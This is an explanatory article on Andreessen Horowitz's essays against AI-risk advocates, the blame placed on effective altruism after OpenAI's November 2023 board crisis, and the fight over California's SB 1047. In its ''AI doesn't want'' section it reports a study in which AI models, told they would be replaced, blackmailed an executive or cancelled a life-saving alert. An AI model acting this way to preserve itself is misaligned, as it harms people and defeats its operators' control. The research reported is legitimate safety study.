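# Andreessen Horowitz and the backlash against effective altruism after the 2023 OpenAI crisis

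## Effective altruism, Andreessen Horowitz and the essays of 2023

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is a Californian venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Andreessen became known in the 1990s for co-creating Mosaic, the web browser that led to Netscape. By March 2026 the firm managed at least $90 billion. It has invested heavily in AI. It co-led an early round for the voice company ElevenLabs in 2023, became a main backer of the French developer Mistral AI, and led the $2 billion seed round of Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. In 2023 Andreessen became one of the loudest critics of people who think AI may cause a catastrophe.

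Those people overlap with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. EA began with charities for the global poor. Part of it then turned to existential risk, above all from AI. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the largest donor to AI safety work, and many researchers entered the field through EA. But many AI safety groups have no ties to EA, and many effective altruists work on poverty or farm animal welfare.

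Sam Bankman-Fried was another big donor. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich to give the money away. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after sending customers' deposits to his trading firm, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. EA lost a major source of grants and much of its public standing.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement whose name parodies EA. Its earliest known text is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors, including @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Adherents want companies to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as they can. They consider the existential risk from AI negligible and trust competition over regulation to deal with whatever risk there is. They call their opponents "doomers", who think AI may cause a catastrophe, or "decels" (decelerationists), who want to slow AI development. Andreessen put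 "e/acc" in his social media profile.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The first of his two essays appeared on a16z's website on 6 June 2023. A week earlier, several leading AI scientists and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) rejects four fears about AI (that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality) and accepts a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things. He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the AI race. That same month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told the analyst Ben Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and he could not let it continue.

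Before discussing the dangers of AI, Andreessen asks who is demanding the rules. He uses a model that the economist Bruce Yandle set out in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As Lee tells the story behind it in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because legal drink competed with their moonshine, but their profits alone might never have persuaded a legislature. Baptists sincerely believed Sunday drinking was evil, and they supplied the argument for a ban that profited the bootleggers.

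Andreessen applies the story to national Prohibition and then to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe in existential risk ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation shields a few approved AI vendors from startups and open-source competitors. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry or company shapes rules to serve its own interests. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent, writing that reformers promoted it as the cure for banks that were "too big to fail" and that the same banks are now much larger.

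This is his best argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone being wrong about AI. He says that reformers end up as cover for profiteers "even when the Baptists are right". Altman had provided a recent example three weeks before the essay, when he asked a Senate panel for a new agency to license the most capable AI models, a requirement that a rich laboratory can meet far more easily than a startup. Someone who fears AI could accept the argument and conclude that lawmakers should write the rules with small developers in mind.

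He then stretches the model by writing that anyone who draws a salary or receives grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. But the bootlegger in the original story profits from the ban itself, because it removes a competitor. A university researcher who publishes a worrying report gains nothing comparable from a licensing law. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay line by line, followed the link Andreessen gives for his claim that universities pay people to attack AI. Jacobs says it leads to Stanford researchers who had studied AI's possible benefits and dangers and found many benefits along with some causes for concern. Yandle calls his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and Andreessen makes it cruder by counting everyone paid to worry about AI as a profiteer.

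The test also applies to Andreessen. An investor in AI startups gains from light regulation, just as a large laboratory might gain from licensing. Deregulation needs Baptists too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had served in several US administrations, applies the model to a deregulatory period and calls the phenomenon universal. Andreessen makes the moral case himself when he calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation that we have to ourselves, to our children". This doesn't make him wrong, but it puts him in the same position as the people he accuses, with a financial interest and a sincere-sounding cause that both favor the same policy. Thompson raised the matter at the start of the Stratechery interview, saying that he mostly avoided venture capitalists because they tend to talk up their own investments. Andreessen joked that the other guests were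 no doubt "pure as the driven snow", and later said that the industry had a duty to explain itself.

### "AI doesn't want"

Andreessen discusses extinction only briefly. He argues that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error". In his view, animals and people are the product of billions of years of struggle for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

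Andreessen expanded on this in the Stratechery interview. He argued that evolution works through conflict and has wired living things for it, while a machine has only "what we design into it". Thompson then brought up the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. It rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Andreessen found this absurd. He said a machine clever enough to evade every human control would not be stupid enough to care only about paperclips, and that chatbots could already argue well about morality. Thompson answered that Andreessen was also separating intelligence from goals, since he expected superhuman intelligence to arrive without any will. Andreessen compared the doomers' theory to the Marxist idea of false consciousness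 but did not really answer the objection.

The risk case assumes a system that pursues some objective, whether its makers chose that objective or training instilled it by accident, and that treats human interference as an obstacle. It doesn't require the system to be alive or to have an animal's appetite for conquest. A chess program will take an opponent's queen without having any feelings about winning. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from the venture capital firm Point Nine, was one of the sharper replies to Andreessen. It nominated his "AI doesn't want" sentence for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words, and complained that he was psychoanalysing his opponents instead of answering them.

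In 2023 both sides argued mostly from first principles, but there is now some evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional firm. Each model then read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a harsher scenario, most of the models at least sometimes cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

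The researchers had built these situations to leave the models few other ways out, and they reported no such behaviour in real use, so the experiment does not prove that an AI system will plot against anyone outside a laboratory. But it is hard to maintain that "it doesn't have goals", in any sense that matters for safety, when software responds to news of its replacement with blackmail. Asked by Stratechery what would change his mind, Andreessen said it would be an AI that woke up and did "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", and gave the example of one that hired a hitman to kill him. Blackmail in a simulation falls well short of that, but it is much closer than anything a toaster can do. By the spring of 2026 he was also making a different argument, which could be true whatever goals AI systems turn out to have. According to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent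 Breakthroughs* (2026), he thinks utopians and doomers alike expect change to come too fast in a messy world of eight billion people.

The same experiment bears on Andreessen's charge that the case for AI risk is unscientific. He asks "What is the testable hypothesis?" and what would falsify it. The complaint had some force in 2023, when much of the literature consisted of long chains of reasoning about machines that did not exist, with no measure of how near the danger was. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting for the result, but researchers can test the claims behind it, for instance by checking whether models deceive their operators or resist replacement. When Thompson asked for the testable hypothesis behind the optimistic view, Andreessen replied by asking whether today's systems were seizing their computers and declaring themselves "emperor of earth". That test gives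 no warning, because it can refute the optimistic view only after the catastrophe has begun. He also doesn't apply his standard to his own claim, elsewhere in the essay, that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

### The cult argument

Having called the believers unscientific, Andreessen says he will do something he would not normally do and question their motives. He offers three explanations.

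Andreessen's first explanation for warnings about AI is vanity. When Robert Oppenheimer agonised over the atomic bomb, John von Neumann remarked that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen thinks this is why some of the people building AI also warn about it. The mismatch between their work and their warnings is real, but some of them explain it differently, saying that if somebody is going to make the technology, they would rather it were somebody careful. His second explanation is money. "AI safety expert" and "AI risk researcher" are paid jobs, and he concludes that such people "are paid to be doomers". His third is that "AI risk" has become a cult.

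The words "effective altruism" do not appear in Andreessen's essay, so a reader would have to infer that he was calling EA a cult. He comes close to naming it when he lists "until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried" among the wealthy donors to the cult he describes, in a passage that links to a *Fortune* story about FTX, AI safety research and effective altruism. His evidence of cult behaviour includes a link to a personal account, on the forum LessWrong, of life in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality. Both organisations belong to the rationalist community, which overlaps with EA but is distinct from it.

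He makes the case by pasting his own glosses into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism. Laid out in order, it runs as follows:

1. A millenarian movement expects a total transformation of society, believes that only dramatic events can bring it about or avert it, and promises vindication to a devout few.
2. People who worry about AI risk expect such a transformation, demand bans and air strikes to prevent it, and look forward to being proved right.
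3. So AI risk is a millenarian apocalypse cult.
4. Its members sound extreme because they have worked themselves into a frenzy. They have no secret knowledge that would justify the alarm.
5. The extreme beliefs of a cult should not decide a society's laws.
6. So lawmakers should not act on the warnings.

The definition is too broad. Anyone who warned in the 1950s that a nuclear war would end civilisation, and that only drastic disarmament could prevent it, would have met most of it. Andreessen himself meets the part about transformation, since he calls AI quite possibly the most important and best thing civilisation has ever created and expects it to improve nearly everything. When Thompson put a version of this point to him in the Stratechery interview, Andreessen answered that he expects the gains to come a step at a time, with people learning as they go. That is a real difference of temperament,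 but many people in AI safety would also describe themselves that way.

Andreessen's description of what believers in AI risk demand reflects an extreme position in the field. The air strikes he mentions come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, notes that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic of AI" and that Andreessen generalises from Yudkowsky's position to that of AI's critics as a whole. The statement that Hinton and Altman signed the week before Andreessen's essay called for the risk to be a global priority, but did not mention bombing.

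Andreessen also argues from the believers' psychology to what lawmakers should do, but neither a person's emotional state nor their investments determine whether they are right. He partly concedes this, writing that a moral panic may inflate "a legitimate concern" and that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives without considering their arguments on the merits. His own discussion of the merits consists of little more than the paragraph about toasters and the demand for a testable hypothesis.

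Part of the argument still holds, because most legislators cannot assess the technical case and have to go by who is worried and how many of them there are. If the worried people mostly know one another, read the same books and draw on the same few donors, legislators have a sound reason to give their number less weight. That reason applies much less to Hinton, who did the founding research on neural networks and became alarmed late, after a decade at Google. Andreessen has another answer for such people. He told Stratechery that inventors are bad prophets, as the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear power had shown. When Thompson asked why that would not apply to the inventor of a web browser, Andreessen said he was "just one voice among many".

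### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which a16z posted four months later, on 16 October, is harsher in tone. It sets out a general creed of growth, markets and technology in more than 5,000 words, most of them in one-line paragraphs that begin "We believe". Only a small part of it is about AI. Fortune (2023) observed that both essays, despite their optimistic titles, were largely attacks on Andreessen's ideological opponents.

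The June essay had treated caution about AI as an error with suspect motives. The manifesto treats it as a moral crime: any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and deaths that the blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". This reasoning is partly sound, because delay does kill people if AI would have cured diseases sooner. But if there is some chance that haste kills people, those deaths should count too, and the manifesto leaves them out by assuming there is no such chance.

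It also has a section headed "The Enemy", where Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" carried out under twelve names. "Existential risk" is first on his list, which also includes "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says many of the ideas behind the campaign derive from Communism. He doesn't name effective altruism here either.

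The third addition is a list of 56 "patron saints" of techno-optimism, which opens with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two of the four people who wrote the founding e/acc newsletter. Their place at the top may mean little, because the list is alphabetical by first name and the "@" sign sorts ahead of the letters. Their inclusion matters more, because it put two anonymous accounts alongside Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace on the website of one of the world's largest venture firms. Some of the other names fit poorly with the argument. Bertrand Russell spent his last decades campaigning against the danger that nuclear weapons would destroy mankind. Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of a technological singularity, which Andreessen had described to Stratechery in June as the utopian root of doomerism.

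It is a little unclear how far the firm stands behind these views. According to a notice under the manifesto on a16z's website, posts express the views of individual staff, not the firm. But Andreessen closed the June essay by pledging the support of "my firm and I" to AI's builders, and on 1 January 2026 a16z reposted the conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto, with a link to the full text.

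Published the day after the manifesto, Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen could have made a powerful case that slowing technology is riskier than the technology itself, but that his list of enemies spoiled it. The article noted that his own firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employs a large trust and safety workforce. It also pointed to Bankman-Fried's trial, then under way, where witnesses were testifying about what happens when a company pursues growth and ignores risk management. Axios acknowledged that Andreessen would bristle at the comparison, since a16z had not invested in FTX, but worried that readers with poorer judgment than his could use the manifesto to justify ignoring reasonable limits along with obstructive ones.

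## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A month after the manifesto appeared, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman as chief executive and gave almost no explanation. Two of the four directors who voted him out had long-standing ties to effective altruism. Over the following weekend, many people in Silicon Valley blamed doomers for the firing.

### The firing and the return

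OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and did not want a single for-profit company to control it. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that four years later they found even $1 billion would not go far, so they set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to take investors' money. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to shareholders or staff, and could halt the work on AGI.

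By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at a Georgetown University think tank. Three other directors had left that year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were now enough to remove Altman.

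Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed Altman's dismissal on 16 November and announced it the next day. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quotes their reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday it appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had apologised that morning for his part in the firing, signed too. Overnight on 21–22 November, OpenAI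 announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

### The reaction

Andreessen wrote little of what people remember from that weekend. Lichtenberg (2023) reports in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday 18 November and reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of a Michigan company called General Fabrication. Parlmer had told "doomer people" that they had shot their shot "with this ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was ready to throw them out of polite company.

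The owner of Beff Jezos, one of the two e/acc accounts on Andreessen's list of patron saints, replied to Parlmer that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He added that nobody would trust EAs and doomers again, and advised his followers to make sure their own boards were friendly to e/acc. *Forbes* identified him that December as the startup founder Guillaume Verdon.

Lichtenberg does not report that Andreessen reposted that reply. None of the posts in the article contains the word "cult", and the article does not quote Andreessen's partners at the firm, such as Martin Casado. A repost is a kind of endorsement, and anyone who had read the June essay could guess what Andreessen thought. But the headline suggests a storm, while the article includes only one word of his own and one repost.

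Other people said more, in their own names. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quotes Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as saying that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue it. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, included no such condition when he wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism might have set back the benefits of AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who later became an adviser to President Trump, attacked the nonprofit itself and did not mention EA in the post that Lichtenberg quotes. He said that OpenAI should become an ordinary corporation and that founders and investors with "skin in the game" should replace the board.

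According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The press mostly took the same line. A *Wall Street Journal* headline said a "fervent belief" had split Silicon Valley and fuelled the blowup. Roberts, an editor at Fortune, noted that this was the second November in a row in which a startup run by a man named Sam had imploded, and that both startups had links to EA. He admitted that nobody could be sure how much EA had contributed, but thought the movement would very likely become even less popular. He also raised the idea of a cult, but applied it to Sutskever, who had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" and had burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI. Roberts did not know whether Sutskever was an effective altruist.

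The news site Semafor argued that EA's insularity and inexperience had helped cause the crisis, and that its followers were more effective "on message boards than in boardrooms". It also quoted Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has put millions into nonprofits linked to EA and into AI startups. Tallinn said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them.

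Some effective altruists complained that people were misreading Tallinn's remark as a turn against EA. They had a point, since the important word in the remark is "voluntary". Tallinn was saying that a few well-meaning directors cannot restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake. Someone who believes that has a reason to want binding rules, which Andreessen opposed.

By December, The Free Press had described a fight between EA and e/acc for the soul of Silicon Valley and concluded that with Altman back "the e/accs are in control". It pointed its readers to Andreessen's June essay and cited an unnamed source who said that almost all the employees who threatened to quit had the e/acc mindset. At least some of them may have signed the threat to quit for financial reasons, because the firing had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

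On the Monday of the crisis, Platformer argued that the affair had made AI safety people look like "laughingstocks". It blamed the board for much of this, saying that the board's refusal to explain itself had let Altman become the hero of the story.

### The directors' ties to EA

Toner had clear ties to effective altruism. She discovered the movement as a student in Melbourne and later worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell and at Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of both organisations, invited her to take over his seat on OpenAI's board. McCauley had also worked in the movement. Before the firing, OpenAI had nevertheless claimed that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* calls that claim "bullshit", although the article, a reply to Semafor, is mostly sympathetic to the directors.

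Semafor had counted D'Angelo as a third director with "deep ties" to EA because he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and voiced similar worries about AI. Obsolete asked several long-time effective altruists, and none of them thought D'Angelo was one. Toner had 87 mentions on the movement's main online forum, McCauley had 24 and D'Angelo had none. Counting mentions is a crude method, but D'Angelo's absence from the forum makes deep ties seem unlikely. Semafor also described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to EA, to which Obsolete replied that Alan Turing had worried about superintelligent machines too.

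EA had two of the board's six votes, which was not enough to dismiss anyone. Anyone who blames EA for the firing has to explain why D'Angelo and Sutskever also voted for it.

### Who wanted Altman out

Most of the evidence on this comes from a 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, and the trial took place that spring. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman. Musk's lawyers had an incentive to collect unflattering testimony about Altman, so their choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But the witnesses were under oath, and they agree about where the firing began.

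The crisis began when Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to the board. *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (Reuters, 2026) reports his testimony that he spent about a year collecting evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying". He wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo in particular, and thought the right response was to fire Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been considering this for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He also said he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023. Toner's testimony matches his, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), which reports her saying that the process started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns.

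Many of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). She had given Altman a written list of complaints as early as September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her describing her criticisms as "completely management related". After the firing, she backed Altman's return and did not tell her staff how much she had contributed to his removal. Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

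D'Angelo had his own grievances, according to Toner's account in deposition excerpts published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). In April 2023 Altman told the board that D'Angelo should step down over a conflict of interest, because Quora sold a chatbot product that used models from OpenAI and its rivals. The board had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training competing models would disqualify a director. Toner suspected that Altman wanted D'Angelo gone because he had begun to take oversight seriously. Later D'Angelo heard people at a dinner ask about OpenAI's startup fund and requested an explanation. The board then learned that Altman owned the fund, even though he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. A director might object to that regardless of their views on superintelligence.

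### Candour and safety

Several people said at the time that the board had not fired Altman over safety. According to Platformer, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not acted over "malfeasance" or over how the company handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

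The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, reached a similar conclusion in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. According to that summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". McCauley doubted that Taylor, one of the two directors overseeing the review, could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board.

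The directors' own evidence is less tidy. On a podcast in May 2024 Toner accused Altman of concealing his ownership of the startup fund and of failing to warn the board about ChatGPT, whose release she discovered on Twitter. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In McCauley's deposition, a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had counted against Altman:

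1. He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
2. He said that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.
3. He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that board's review.
4. He did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
5. He falsely claimed McCauley had said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
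6. He falsely claimed the legal department had said that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, needed no safety review.

Four of the six items on the lawyer's list concern safety oversight. The lawyer chose the items, so the list may exaggerate the share about safety, but Murati separately supported the last one. She testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he said the legal department had excused a new model from review (Peters, 2026). Lightcap's denial was therefore too broad. Shear's narrower denial can still be true, because none of the six items is about whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. The directors were complaining that they could not supervise safety if Altman misinformed them about it.

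The directors' beliefs probably did affect how seriously they took Altman's conduct. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes an earlier split at OpenAI, when Dario Amodei and others left to found its rival Anthropic. Hao writes that Amodei took very seriously the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation, so he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a potential danger to humanity and not just ordinary executive manoeuvring. McCauley seems to have reasoned in a similar way. She testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" as she was coming to doubt the board's control over the company. A director who expected ChatGPT to be just a profitable product might have settled for a reprimand.

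The search for a safety expert comes closest to what Beff Jezos had in mind, and a critic could call it an attempt by a movement to pack the board. The candidates were Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman preferred people with commercial backgrounds, and he and the directors who wanted a safety expert deadlocked. The nonprofit existed to make AGI safe and beneficial, so it is hardly sinister that its directors wanted a colleague who had studied the subject, and they argued about it openly with Altman.

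The quarrel over Toner's research paper is weaker evidence than it first appears. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published the paper, which criticised OpenAI's product launches and compared them unfavourably with Anthropic's approach. Altman complained that it could cause trouble while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Sutskever largely agreed, calling the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and at one point supported asking Toner to leave. The damage to Altman came instead from the fifth item on McCauley's list, his alleged misreporting of what McCauley had said about Toner.

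### What the board did next

The days after the firing gave the critics some of their best material. On the Saturday, the directors discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. In The Verge's live coverage of the trial, Field and Lopatto (2026) quote her reply that the merger was "worth considering among our set of difficult options". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

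At the October 2025 deposition, OpenAI's own lawyer went through the connections between the board and Anthropic. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky had helped to found, and Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, who had co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. These connections are poor evidence that a merger was the motive for firing Altman, because Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach, and the known talks took place after the firing, when the board needed someone to run the company.

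Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent with the mission. Her answer must have sounded fanatical to an investor, and Sutskever thought that at that moment it was "definitely" wrong. Yet Altman and his co-founders had deliberately set up a board whose duty was to humanity, and that duty is meaningless if the directors can never put it ahead of the company's survival.

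The complaint about competence holds up better. The directors made their decision without hearing Altman's or Brockman's side or consulting Microsoft or any other investor. Sutskever had taken much of his evidence from Murati without checking it with the other people involved. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. But this is a weak argument against EA in particular. As Obsolete pointed out, half of the people who fired Altman had co-founded companies worth billions of dollars and held senior posts in them. These two, D'Angelo and Sutskever, were the ones without deep ties to the movement.

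Little in the testimony supports Armstrong's claim of a "decel" coup, since the complaints were about honesty and oversight, not about getting OpenAI to slow down. Nothing in it shows that effective altruists infiltrated the company to depose its chief executive, either. The part of the charge that holds up is that two people shaped by EA held board seats when Sutskever needed votes, and that they were willing to risk an $86 billion company over the chief executive's honesty. If friends of Altman had held those seats, Sutskever would presumably have kept waiting.

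## California's AI safety bill and the firm's election spending

Three weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI, Andreessen's co-founder announced that their firm would start spending money on elections. In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters". It would support candidates who favoured technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off important technologies". On AI, he wanted the law to govern how systems behave without "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its scale. He named Big Tech as the opponent and accused it of seeking regulatory capture to protect its monopolies. He did not mention effective altruism, doomers or existential risk.

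Politico's reporting was another source of the idea that EA was a hidden power in Washington. In October 2023, within days of Andreessen's manifesto, Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He warned that their focus on an AI apocalypse might crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the story for Fortune and called the influence covert. Politico's later *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found such staff in all three Senate offices that majority leader Chuck Schumer had enlisted to investigate AI.

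This charge was better documented than Andreessen's cult argument because it identified a funder and the jobs it paid for. It also overlapped with his point about reformers giving cover to big laboratories. But people who object that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from more immediate harms may well want more regulation of today's AI, which a16z did not want.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood that June. It covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, about ten times as many as any existing model. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, guard the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing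 it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable. The state's attorney general could sue violators.

The bill's three sponsors were Economic Security California Action, a youth-led AI campaign group called Encode Justice, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The center is the nonprofit behind the extinction statement that Hinton and Altman signed in 2023. According to Pirate Wires, a technology news site critical of the bill, the center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, so the bill did have a connection to EA. But a lawyer for the political arm said the center had set it up partly because Wiener got in touch, which doesn't fit the claim that the movement got an unwitting politician to introduce its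 bill.

### The firm's case against the bill

The a16z partner who most clearly tied the bill to EA was Martin Casado, who leads much of the firm's AI investing. In August 2024, on Sriram Krishnan's podcast *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a host asked him who was funding the bill. He called it "the classic Baptist and Bootleggers that Marc likes to talk about". He said the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made rich, clever people afraid of AI well before ChatGPT, and that billionaires including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn had then put money behind that fear. He said the Center for AI Safety came from "this kind of Doomer line" and that the people involved had close ties to effective altruism. He thought they were sincere and believed they knew better than everyone else. Krishnan, who also worked at a16z, called the bill "a projection of a lot of the EA versus optimism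 debates", though he spent much of the hour putting the other side's arguments to Casado.

Casado could point to Baptists, who sincerely believed in the bill, but struggled to identify a bootlegger, who would profit from it. He suggested Wiener, but his complaint was that Wiener didn't understand the subject, which is not a financial motive. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI, all obvious candidates, as opponents of the bill, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Pirate Wires named a more plausible candidate, Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose compliance tools might supply the audits that the bill required. Hendrycks later gave up his stake in Gray Swan.

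Outside a16z, the newsletter From the New World used blunter language, blaming the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who, it said, were paying the salaries of the Center for AI Safety.

Most of the firm's published case against the bill does not depend on EA. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, a question-and-answer piece with another a16z partner, Midha (2024) called the safety concerns "largely science fiction" and the bill "blatant regulatory capture", but did not mention who had paid for it. In August the firm sent Wiener a letter listing seven objections, none of them about the sponsors' beliefs (a16z, 2024).

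The objection about startups was weak. The firm said that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors. Casado, who worked with several companies planning training runs of that size, told Krishnan much the same but called it his "biased view". The firm also warned that at least three existing models, including GPT-4, exceeded the bill's threshold. But it used the threshold for fine-tuning, or further training of a model the bill already covered, which was 3 × 10^25 operations. The three models' makers had trained them from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26. Midha predicted that cheaper computing would bring ever smaller companies under the law. But the law covered only models that also cost $100 million, so falling prices would exempt some of them.

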